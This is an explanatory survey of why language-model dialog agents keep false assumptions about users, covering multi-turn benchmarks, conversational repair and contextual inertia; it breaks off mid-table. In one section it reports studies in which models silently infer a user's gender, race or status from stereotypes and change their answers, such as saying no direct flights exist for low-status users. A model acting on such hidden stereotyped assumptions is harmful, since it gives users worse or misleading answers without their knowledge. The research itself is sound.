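# Why language-model dialog agents get stuck on false assumptions about the user, and how well recovery strategies work

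## What does it mean for a dialog agent to be stuck on a false assumption?

A dialog agent is a language model that works on a task through a conversation of several turns with a user, with or without tools such as a search function or a booking system. Examples include travel assistants, customer-service chatbots and coding assistants. The agent has to make assumptions about who the user is, what they want, what they know and what they have said. Sometimes one of these assumptions is false, and the agent keeps asking questions and making proposals that would make sense only if the assumption were true. Researchers in several fields have studied parts of this failure, often under different names.

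A user wants to book a flight. The agent asks what departure time works, and the user answers "Not before 6 p.m." The agent mistakenly records a departure before 6 p.m. and offers some afternoon flights, which the user turns down. The agent then asks which airline the user prefers, whether they want an aisle or window seat, and how much they will pay, and offers another afternoon flight. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) uses this misreading to illustrate a method for tracing such errors. The questions about airline, seat and price are an invented continuation.

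Four things go wrong in this conversation, and any of them can occur without the others.

The problem starts with a false assumption, which an agent can make without misreading any words. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes two software agents arranging a meeting. One tells the other to schedule it for 2 PM and the other confirms, but both have wrongly presumed that they share a time zone. Their assumption filled a gap that neither had noticed. A human user leaves the same kind of gap by making an underspecified request, one that omits details the agent needs.

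The flight agent then commits to its assumption. It could treat "before 6 p.m." as a guess and check it with a single question, but it treats it as settled and builds on it. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found this pattern in simulated conversations where users revealed their needs gradually. The models made assumptions in early turns, attempted final solutions too soon and then relied too heavily on those attempts.

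Because the agent has committed to its assumption, it considers only flights that leave before six, and no answer about airline, seat or price can lead to the flight the user wants. Each question is sensible on its own. But when such turns continue without bringing the user any closer to that flight, the conversation is in a loop, even if the questions share no words.

The last element is the failed recovery. Recovery here means dropping or revising the false assumption and then completing the user's task, and the user's refusal should have triggered it. But Morosini and colleagues point out that a refusal shows only that the proposal was wrong, not which earlier interpretation made it wrong. The user might have disliked the price or the airline. The flight agent acts as if it needs more details, when it actually has one detail backwards.

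Most experiments measure only one or two of these stages, and a result about one stage should not count as a result about the whole process. A model can keep giving a wrong answer without asking any pointless questions, and it may ask them even when it has made no false assumption.

### What the agent reads and what it has concluded

A language model does not ordinarily remember the chat from one reply to the next. Before each reply, the surrounding software gives it the whole conversation so far, including its own messages, and the model processes all of it again. By default, developers who follow Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* send the full history with each request and add each reply to it before the next user message. (With a newer option, still in beta, Anthropic's servers keep the conversation and the developer sends only what is new.) Developers can also edit the history, including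 by writing earlier "assistant" messages themselves.

The flight agent's mistaken proposals therefore stay in its context for the rest of the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context pollution" for cases where errors, inventions or habits of style in earlier replies spread into later ones. In one real conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a technique for reducing complex data to a few dimensions, and three turns later asked for a different technique, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote the new version correctly when the old code was not in its context, but when it was, the model carried over a distance measure from the UMAP version and introduced a bug. This example shows only that earlier content can persist, since the model switched techniques as asked and made no false assumption about what the user wanted.

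Morosini and colleagues call the agent's accumulated interpretation of the conversation its working state, which is distinct from the transcript. In the flight example, the working state contains "before 18:00", even though the transcript contains "Not before 6 p.m." throughout and the agent can reread it at every turn. Their method requires the working state to be an explicit list of constraints. An ordinary chatbot may keep no such list, in which case an observer has to infer its working state from what it proposes and asks.

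A clarifying question asks the user for information the agent needs to understand the request. In the agent design from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a model reads the dialogue and either answers "NO" or writes one concise question about the user's intent. Its instructions forbid questions that a tool could answer and questions it has already asked. The flight agent's questions about airline, seat and price would pass all of these rules, which suggests that useless questions are hard to catch by their form.

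Experiments with real people are expensive and hard to repeat, so much of the research uses a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user, usually with a hidden goal or hidden facts. Laban and Hayashi cut existing task instructions into pieces, gave the simulator all the pieces, and had it reveal at most one per turn. For example, a maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs might begin with only the question of when he will be ready. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that the simulator or the other automatic components had made errors in fewer than 5%.

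Laban and Hayashi also describe their simulated conversations as idealised, since the user always supplies enough information in the end, and they expect real conversations to go worse. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained user simulators on real sessions with a mental-health chatbot, and found that general-purpose models without such training did not reproduce the negative and resistant behaviour of real users. This is a more specific reason for caution about simulations, because this failure depends so much on how the agent handles a refusal.

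One proposed remedy is self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own output, either unaided or after feedback. Morosini and colleagues read the earlier research as showing that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often fix an error once told where it is.

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another person believes, wants, knows or intends, and to use that inference. İnan and colleagues object that agents built on this idea mostly try to predict other people, when they could establish a shared understanding with them through dialogue.

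### Three failures that look similar

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a word or phrase. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), this has happened since the early days of large language models, particularly when the model always or almost always picks the most likely continuation. The problem became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a subtler form, in which the model repeats the same argument in meaningful sentences, so filters for repeated strings miss it. A model can fall into either kind of loop while working alone on a maths problem, whereas the flight agent's loop exists only in relation to what a particular user wants.

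A more similar case is a tool-using agent that repeats an action after seeing it fail. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), agents that planned one step at a time often repeated a call with identical arguments after an error or an empty result. With Gemini-3-Flash, they made at least one repeated call in 30–45% of task instances on two question-answering benchmarks. Agents that planned the whole sequence ahead did so in 1.9% of instances on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other.

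Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured one possible cause in six small models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four candidate actions, their probability of choosing the call that failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the transcript. Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure, and calculated that the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Something similar could keep a flight agent offering afternoon flights, since its earlier offers are also in the transcript. But the experiments tested tool calls and program repairs, where the error messages made clear which action had failed, and a user's "no" is seldom that precise.

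The last case that resembles a stuck agent is one where the user holds the false belief, for instance when they ask a maths question that has no answer. The problem is then in the request, so even an agent that understood the user perfectly would have to deal with it.

### How people repair a misunderstanding

People often misread each other but rarely get stuck for long, because they use practices that conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, call repair. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) distinguishes between speakers correcting themselves and being corrected by others. A repair has a trouble source (whatever caused the difficulty), an initiation (the signal that something is wrong), and a completion (the fix).

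The kind of repair that matters most for dialog agents comes after the other party has replied. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, observes that a reply shows how its speaker understood the previous remark, so the first speaker can notice a misunderstanding and correct it. In one recording, made at a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters, and she tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. Analysts call this third position repair because the correction comes third, after the misunderstood remark and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding.

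Schegloff found that such corrections tend to open with "no", may then reject the mistaken reading ("I don't mean that"), and usually end with the correction itself, often introduced by "I mean". Speakers often leave out one part or another. People correct chatbots in the same way. The student messages to ChatGPT in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) include "no i mean without using boolean" and "no i mean about me". *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) presents the first large dataset of these corrections for conversational question-answering systems.

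On this view, the flight user's first refusal is an incomplete repair. The user rejects the offer but doesn't add "I meant after six", so the agent has little information about what to correct. If the user had added that and the agent had still offered afternoon flights, it would be a more serious kind of failure.

The agent's questions make matters worse when they don't show the user what it has assumed. An offer of a 3 p.m. flight shows the user how the agent understood the departure time, but questions about aisle or window seats give the user no new evidence of what went wrong. According to the summary of Schegloff in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), third position repair is valuable because it comes before the misunderstanding becomes the basis for later action.

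Language models differ in how they respond to repair. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) asked five models about 5,100 maths questions, roughly half of them unanswerable. They then challenged every answer in three ways: by asking "Are you sure?", by asking whether the specific answer was correct, and by suggesting a different number. GPT-4o kept 72–77% of its wrong answers, however the challenge was worded. A DeepSeek model corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers to the solvable questions, but kept only 57–69% of its correct ones.

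All five models are now well behind the best available. The study is also relevant only to how models react to a challenge. The original errors were about arithmetic or unanswerable questions, and "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information, unlike a correction such as "no, I meant after six."

### Recovery in older spoken systems

Designers of telephone dialogue systems faced a version of this problem long before language models, mainly because speech recognition was poor. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, separated misunderstandings, where the system gets a wrong interpretation, from non-understandings, where it gets none. After a non-understanding, a system might repeat its question, give more help the second time, and transfer the caller to a person after a third failure. They tested ten ways to recover from non-understandings, with 46 participants using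 a conference-room booking system, and counted a recovery as successful if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn. When the system picked among the ten at random, moving on to another question worked best, at 64.4%, compared with 48.6% for asking the caller to rephrase and 33.7% for asking them to repeat.

Those rates do not apply to the flight agent, because its error is a misunderstanding. The agent already moves on, to airlines and seats, and it keeps the false departure time when it does. A system that has understood nothing at least detects that it hasn't understood. Bohus and Rudnicky considered detection the main difficulty with misunderstandings, and explicit or implicit confirmation the usual remedy. In their data, each misunderstanding reduced the chance of completing the task about 2.2 times as much as each non-understanding.

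*On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes an early attempt to detect misunderstandings from callers' replies. The DIALOGOS system asked callers to confirm details of a trip and expected a yes or a no. If a caller stated the detail again instead, the system could take this as a sign that it had misunderstood and ask a new yes/no question about it.

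## How often do conversations fail this way?

Most of the numbers on this failure come from Laban and Hayashi's simulated conversations and from later experiments that copy their design. These experiments measure how much worse models do when they start work with incomplete information, but not how often an agent then asks useless questions.

### One request in five messages

The snowball problem shows how Laban and Hayashi divide up an instruction. A boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to collect 60. The pieces are roughly these:

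1. When will Jay be ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The answer is five hours, since Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and eight melt. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably give three hours, which is right only if nothing melts. When the fifth message arrives, the model has to detect that its answer depended on that assumption and redo the calculation.

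Each model received the same information in three ways: as the original instruction in one message, as a bulleted list of all the pieces in one message, and piece by piece over several turns. The list controls for changes in wording caused by splitting the instruction. If a model handles the list but fails when the same pieces are spread over several turns, those changes are not the cause.

In the conversations, a small model (GPT-4o-mini) played the user and chose whichever piece fitted best, so an agent that asked how fast Jay works would normally get that piece next. Laban and Hayashi did not tell the agents that more information was coming. A conversation ended when the agent gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces, and Laban and Hayashi scored the agent on its best attempt. This scoring favours the piece-by-piece version, where an agent can try several times instead of only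 once, as with a single message.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested fifteen models, from a small Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions across six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of about twenty documents. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

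### How much worse the models did

Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces. Laban and Hayashi describe the overall fall as 25 points, from about 90% to 65%. They also give an average loss of 39%, which they calculated by averaging each model's percentage loss on each task. Captions and summaries, on which models score low even with complete instructions, therefore count as much as maths in that average.

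GPT-4.1 lost 38% on this measure, close to the average. Its scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Complete instruction | List of pieces | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores with the list averaged 95.1% of scores with the complete instruction, so rewording explains little of the loss. The stronger models' scores fell no less than the weaker models' scores, partly because low scores have less room to fall. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated much like the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which may have lowered their scores.

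Laban and Hayashi ran each model ten times on each instruction, so they could separate a drop in aptitude from a rise in unreliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which is roughly its score on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good runs and bad ones.

Suppose a model averages 60% on ten problems. It might solve six of them every time and never solve the other four, in which case its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. Or it might solve every problem in six runs out of ten. Its average is still 60%, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

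In the experiment, moving from complete instructions to conversation lowered the models' aptitude by 16% on average and raised their unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 in good runs and from 70 to 20 in bad runs. Most of the loss therefore came from conversations that the same model could have got right with the same facts, so one failed conversation is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

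Reducing the randomness of the models' output did not solve this. With temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points on complete instructions but stayed at about 30 points in conversation. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the emphasis on unreliability and argues that the root cause is a gap between what users intend and what models take them to intend. The two accounts can be reconciled, because unreliability describes how much scores vary between runs, and a model that misreads the user in only some runs would produce that variation.

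### What went wrong in the conversations

Laban and Hayashi link poor results to four habits of the models, including answering too early. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. They suggest that early answers contain guesses that persist and conflict with what the user says later. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the models may have waited more often on problems that were easier for other reasons.

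The models also built on their old answers when they should have replaced them. On four tasks, the final attempts in a conversation were 20–300% longer than answers to the complete instructions. Even the Python programs that worked were 27% longer, at 850 characters compared with 668. Laban and Hayashi call this "answer bloat" and take it as a sign that the models had kept guesses that new information had overturned. This is the closest of the four habits to an agent keeping a false assumption after the user has contradicted it.

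Messages in the middle of a conversation had less influence than those at either end. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to documents from that turn, and 8% were to documents from the second and third turns. A user's correction might also lose influence after several more messages, although the experiment did not test corrections.

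Finally, longer replies were associated with worse results. For each model and instruction, Laban and Hayashi ranked the ten conversations by the average length of the model's replies. On every one of the six tasks except tool commands, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest. This is better evidence than the comparison of early and late answers, because it compares conversations with the same model and instruction. But the models may have written more because the conversations were already going badly.

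Together these habits look a lot like the first stages of the flight agent's failure, but the evidence that the models were guessing is indirect. The figures cover scores, lengths and citations, not how many conversations contained a false assumption. Most of the guesses would also have been about the task, such as whether snowballs melt, rather than the user.

### Is the test too harsh, or too easy?

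People rarely split a request into the smallest possible pieces. To test whether the number of pieces mattered, Laban and Hayashi split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. The gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 points with the complete instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Splitting an instruction across two messages was therefore enough to cause much of this increase, at least for these instructions, which were more complex than most in the main experiment.

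The effect depends on the task. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time for translation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they had the whole text. They could translate each new pair of sentences and add it to the end without changing what they had already written. Laban and Hayashi expect trouble mainly when the model has to produce something new, the request has several parts, and each new detail affects the whole answer. Booking a flight meets at least the last two conditions.

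Laban and Hayashi describe the experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue. Their simulated user states the goal at the start, never changes its mind and never gives up. All the tasks have answers that software can check or score, so the results may not carry over to open-ended work such as creative writing or advice.

The study also provides little evidence about loops. Its models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, and on four of the six tasks they usually attempted an answer in their first reply. The simulated user passed on the next fact, whereas the flight agent's user has to turn down a bad offer. An automatic classifier labeled each reply, with separate labels for one clarifying question and for several at once, but it was mainly used to find answers to score. Laban and Hayashi do not report how often a model asked for the same thing twice.

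Telling the models in advance that the user would probably leave things out and add them later raised scores by only about 1%. Repeating the user's earlier messages at every turn helped more, but recovered only 15–20% of the loss.

### Newer models

All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the six tasks with newer models and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Results in Python had improved most, with some models losing only 10–20%.

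The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The original 39% is the drop from models' scores on the complete instruction, but The Decoder describes the new figure as the drop from their slightly lower scores on the list of pieces. If that description is right, the comparable figure for the older models would be around 36%.

Other researchers have found the same effect. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which tests a training method, reports that before this training, models scored at least 31% lower on maths problems when the problems were revealed piece by piece rather than all at once.

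In the largest replication, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. They used 750 factual questions that require several steps, such as finding who created a programme and then something about that person. They scored answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. When the models relied on memory alone, splitting the question lowered the average score from 23.0 to 19.0, a loss of 17%. When they had access to passages from a search system, the loss was 11.7%.

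As in the original study, the models' consistency declined more than their capability. With search, unreliability rose 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell 1.9 points.

Handa and Azad also included the list of pieces as a control, and their results on it differ from the original ones. When models worked from memory, rewording the question as a list lowered scores by 2.5 points, and spreading the list over several turns lowered them by another 1.5, for a total loss of four points. With search, rewording accounted for the entire loss on average. Some search methods handled the reworded question badly and then recovered a little in conversation, because each new message triggered another search. The total losses therefore overstate the harm done by the conversation itself.

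Search failures didn't explain the whole drop in scores. Handa and Azad looked at cases where the system had found every relevant passage both for the complete question and for the same question split across turns. The models still scored 11.6 points lower in conversation, which suggests that they had trouble combining evidence from different turns.

Models varied widely in how much they lost in conversation. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but lost 5.4 points on average, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, which ranked fifth on complete questions, lost 0.7. But Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled, meaning that the gap between its good and bad runs widened even though its average barely changed.

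A related problem in programming is that models break code that used to work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested each of six models on 542 tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. This is more relevant to recovery than to false assumptions, since a model can understand a new requirement and still break old code while implementing it.

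On this evidence, the gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026 but did not close. Its remaining size depends heavily on the model and the task, and none of these reruns includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Conversations with real people

Real users leave things out. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025) in which people received complete instructions to carry out through a chat interface, but passed on everything in them only 34% of the time. They also cite Herlihy and colleagues (2024), who found that minor and severe omissions were about equally common in public chat logs. Agents are therefore often missing information, but these figures don't measure how often they fill it in wrongly.

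A language model can check its assumptions about a user by asking questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) examines how much grounding models do in logged conversations. Grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking for clarification or following up on an answer. According to Laban and Hayashi's summary of the results, humans were 15 times more likely than the models to ask follow-up questions.

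The flight agent asks many questions, but none checks whether it has understood the departure time, so the example doesn't conflict with that finding. The logs suggest that an ordinary chatbot is more likely to fail by answering too soon than by asking endless questions. Loops of questions may be more of a risk in agents instructed to interview people, such as booking assistants and coaches.

*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent of this kind, a coaching agent called PITCH. It contacted 12 graduate students twice a day for two weeks, in the morning to plan the day and in the evening to look back on it, which produced 336 conversations with 3,181 turns. PITCH was instructed to keep its evening questions within the context of the morning's conversation, so it might ask whether a student had finished the main paragraph of a literature review as planned. Such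 a question works well unless the student has dropped the plan since the morning, in which case it rests on a false assumption.

The students corrected PITCH's assumptions, and Abbas and colleagues describe the agent as rigid and prone to taking its turn too early. They define a breakdown as any visible moment when the agent and the user lost their shared understanding or the pace of the conversation. This definition is broader than false assumptions and includes replies that were merely unhelpful or dismissive. They counted how often users behaved in various ways, but analysed the breakdowns by theme. The study is good evidence that the problem occurs outside simulations, but its 12 participants were all graduate students using one agent, so it can't show how common the problem is.

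*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on sequences of questions that patients had actually asked, with an automated judge scoring each answer out of 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2. These results are harder to interpret than those from simulated questions, because follow-up questions may be more difficult than opening ones. The conversation itself may therefore not explain the whole drop.

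*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to a loop, though in an experiment without a user. Two copies of a model described different views of a room to each other to answer a question about it. The models kept exploring without converging, while pairs of humans became more precise as they went on.

None of these studies measures how often the complete pattern occurs, in which an agent makes a false assumption about the user, a correction fails, and the agent asks a run of repeated or pointless questions. The 39% and 33% figures are losses in average score, not the share of conversations in which an agent gets stuck. To measure that share, researchers would have to know what the user wanted, identify the turn at which the agent got it wrong, and judge whether each later question could still have helped. Simulations make the first step easy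 because the researchers choose the user's goal. In logs of real conversations, they often have to guess the goal from the same incomplete messages that misled the agent.

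## Why do agents form false assumptions and keep them after being corrected?

An agent forms a false assumption when a request leaves something out and the agent guesses wrong. The agent's own earlier replies then seem to make the guess harder to correct, even though the agent can reread the whole conversation before each reply. Researchers disagree about how much of the failure those earlier replies explain.

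### Filling gaps with what is typical

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a Python function for a simulated user. The function was meant to turn a temperature and a wind speed into a phrase with words such as "breezy", "cold" or "muggy". In one message, the agent asked which units to use, whether the user had cut-offs in mind for these words, and whether the phrases should be short or long. The user replied that they didn't know the units and just wanted a simple phrase. The agent did not repeat its unanswered question about cut-offs. It assumed degrees Fahrenheit and miles per hour and made up its own cut-offs, starting with "freezing" below 32 degrees.

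The user's hidden rules were much simpler, with one cut-off for temperature (15 degrees) and two for wind speed (5 and 10). For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, the correct output was "cold and gentle", but the agent's function returned "freezing with a light breeze". When a more forthcoming simulated user gave the agent the same task, it learned the rules by asking and wrote the function correctly.

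The agent's cut-offs were sensible ones for an ordinary weather report. Liu and colleagues, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that such guesses are a rational response to how developers train models. Training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones, so a model with an incomplete request works out what a typical user would probably mean and answers that. They express the probability of a response R after a conversation C as a sum over the intentions I that the user might have:

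P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here P(I | C) represents how well the model infers what the user wants, and P(R | I) represents how well it carries out a request it has understood. Suppose 80% of travellers who ask for a Friday flight want to leave during the day. An agent that offers only daytime flights will always fail the other 20%, however good it is at finding flights.

*SeDT* (2026), a paper on making long conversations more reliable, summarizes a finding by Herlihy and colleagues (2024) that chatbots often assume the most likely interpretation and respond immediately, and that they are often wrong.

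Liu and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a provisional answer than a string of questions, so an early guess can be reasonable. The guess becomes a problem when the agent starts to treat it as fact. One possible explanation, from Laban and Hayashi, is that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user asked for. Huang and colleagues report a maths conversation in which a detail the model had invented carried over through several turns and led to a wrong answer.

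### When the user lets a wrong guess stand

Users sometimes let an agent's wrong inference or incomplete work stand, which Xie and colleagues call "uncorrected assumptions." These users don't lie or change their goal, but they don't volunteer the correction.

Xie and colleagues identified this behaviour by searching for simulated users who made agents fail. A language model read conversations with an agent and repeatedly rewrote the simulated user's instructions for how to behave, and the search kept the versions that lowered the agent's score. Automatic checks rejected versions in which the user contradicted the goal, invented facts or otherwise made the task impossible. People who reviewed 150 of the resulting failures judged that the user had kept to the task in 148 and identified a specific error by the agent in 143.

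These users lowered GPT-5.4's average score in all 12 test settings, by between 5.8 and 33.7 points. Across seven agents and four subject areas, scores fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 points. But the search targeted any behaviour that hurt the agent's performance, including giving little information and revealing requests one at a time, so these figures don't measure the effect of silence alone. They also depend on which model played the user. In telephone support tasks, the same instructions lowered GPT-5.4's score by 25.3 points when another copy of GPT-5.4 played the user, but by less than 5 points when either of two other models did.

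Xie and colleagues compared 139 failed conversations with successful ones on the same tasks to see which habits went with which errors. Where users left assumptions uncorrected, agents had often trusted reports they had not verified. For example, an agent might accept a user's loose description of a phone's state when it could have run a diagnostic. Xie and colleagues present this as an association, not a proven cause.

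Silence might do harm because, according to Liu and colleagues, models often treat a user's fragmentary next message as confirmation of their assumptions. This inference is usually fair between people. But the user can't detect the flight agent's mistake from its questions about seats, so the user's silence about the departure time doesn't confirm that the agent has it right.

The simulated users in Laban and Hayashi's experiment are passive in the same way, as Liu and colleagues point out, so that experiment shows little about how models respond to explicit corrections.

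### Assumptions about who the user is

Some assumptions never appear in the agent's words. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read information from these numbers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used probes to look for estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023.

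They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of known characteristics, and trained the probes on most of them. The best probes identified the right category in 94–98% of the remaining conversations, depending on the characteristic.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the estimate changed the answers. They shifted the model's internal numbers towards one group or its opposite, such as older adults or adolescents, and asked 30 questions for each characteristic. GPT-4 correctly matched each pair of answers to the intended groups 93–100% of the time. In one case, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available.

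They then built a dashboard that displayed the estimates during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. One man, who had not mentioned his gender, asked what to wear to a party. The dashboard showed that the model had wrongly classified him as female, and so suggested dresses. The participants were few and highly educated, so the accuracy figures may not hold for other people.

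Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out that when a language model writes a conversation for a female user, it tends to convey her gender through stereotypes. Probes trained on such conversations therefore can't separate what users say about themselves from what the model infers from their interests. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status at the start of some conversations but not others. Each conversation then had six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, which were either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

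Stereotypes strongly affected what the models assumed about users who had said nothing about themselves. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%. Yet when the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The assumption was more likely to appear in responses to indirect requests. For example, when asked for a story about "my culture", Llama wrote one that featured Korean street food and K-pop. Asking an agent what it has assumed may therefore fail to reveal the assumption.

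Stating the truth at the start helped, but did not always prevent false assumptions. When later topics were stereotypical of another gender, probes showed that Llama assigned the user the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypical topics also affected Gemma's assumptions about most groups. When white users discussed interests stereotypical of another race, for example, its probe indicated that race more often than the one they had stated.

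These experiments mainly concern how an assumption forms. In part of the dashboard study, participants could correct a wrong estimate with on-screen controls and have the model answer again. Ordinary chatbots have no such controls, and neither study measured whether a user could correct the estimate just by telling the agent. The models tested are also small and much less capable than current ones.

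### Holding on to earlier answers

Agents often fail to recover even when the user objects or supplies the missing fact. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who revealed their requests gradually and also revised or redirected them partway through. They found that performance dropped substantially across model families.

According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that built the dashboard), models keep false assumptions because of contextual inertia, a tendency to stay with their earlier answers and reasoning after new information has made them obsolete. In the paper's example, a model recommends a ride-hailing service to a user in a hurry. When the user changes the budget, the model sticks with hiring a ride and suggests looking for a carpool, which the user has no time to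 do.

They studied two kinds of conversation. In one, the user revealed the facts of a problem piece by piece, as in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. In the other, the user stated the whole problem at the start with some facts wrong, then corrected them one at a time ("No, actually X is 5").

To measure inertia, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's final answer with the one before it and rate the similarity of their reasoning as weak, moderate or strong. The ratings were mostly strong, and almost the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. If the models had kept good reasoning and revised bad reasoning, similarity should have been higher when the final answer was right. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models stick to earlier answers indiscriminately.

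Strong similarity between two answers is weak evidence of inertia by itself. In the snowball problem, a model that replaces "three hours" with "five hours" has corrected its mistake, but both answers will still mention 20 snowballs an hour and a target of 60. Comparing the two groups is more informative, although it shows only that the models didn't change their reasoning more when they needed to than when they didn't.

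Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the cause of each wrong final answer as one of three types: an error in an earlier reply that the model carried forward, an earlier reply that looked correct but set up a misleading context for what came next, or a new mistake at the end, such as an arithmetic slip, after good earlier replies. GPT-4o traced 70–90% of the errors to earlier replies.

That range doesn't describe multi-turn errors in general, because Chen and colleagues included only conversations where the model solved the problem more than 70% of the time when it had all the facts at once. This was a reasonable way to exclude problems that were simply too hard. The range also depends on GPT-4o's classifications, and a transcript may not contain enough evidence to identify the cause of an error. If the flight agent misreads "Not before 6 p.m." anew each time it rereads the conversation,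 its second wrong offer will resemble its first, and a judge might well classify the first as the cause of the second, even though the same misreading produced both.

Explicit corrections often worked, so the results also don't support the strongest version of the claim, that models ignore them. Before any special training, the four small models in the main experiment solved 59–81% of maths problems in which the user corrected wrong facts, and 47–77% of those in which the facts arrived piece by piece. All four did better with corrections than with piecemeal facts, though the comparison is not exact, because a user who makes corrections has at least set out the whole problem at the start.

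### Three explanations and how to test them

Laban and Hayashi emphasise that models are unreliable, since the same model with the same facts does well in one run and badly in the next. Liu and colleagues blame a gap between what users mean and what models infer, and Chen and colleagues blame inertia. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would rescue a conversation that has gone wrong.

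| Change to the failed conversation | If each reply is a matter of luck | If the user's words were unclear | If old replies mislead the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the last reply again | Often works | Rarely works | Rarely works |
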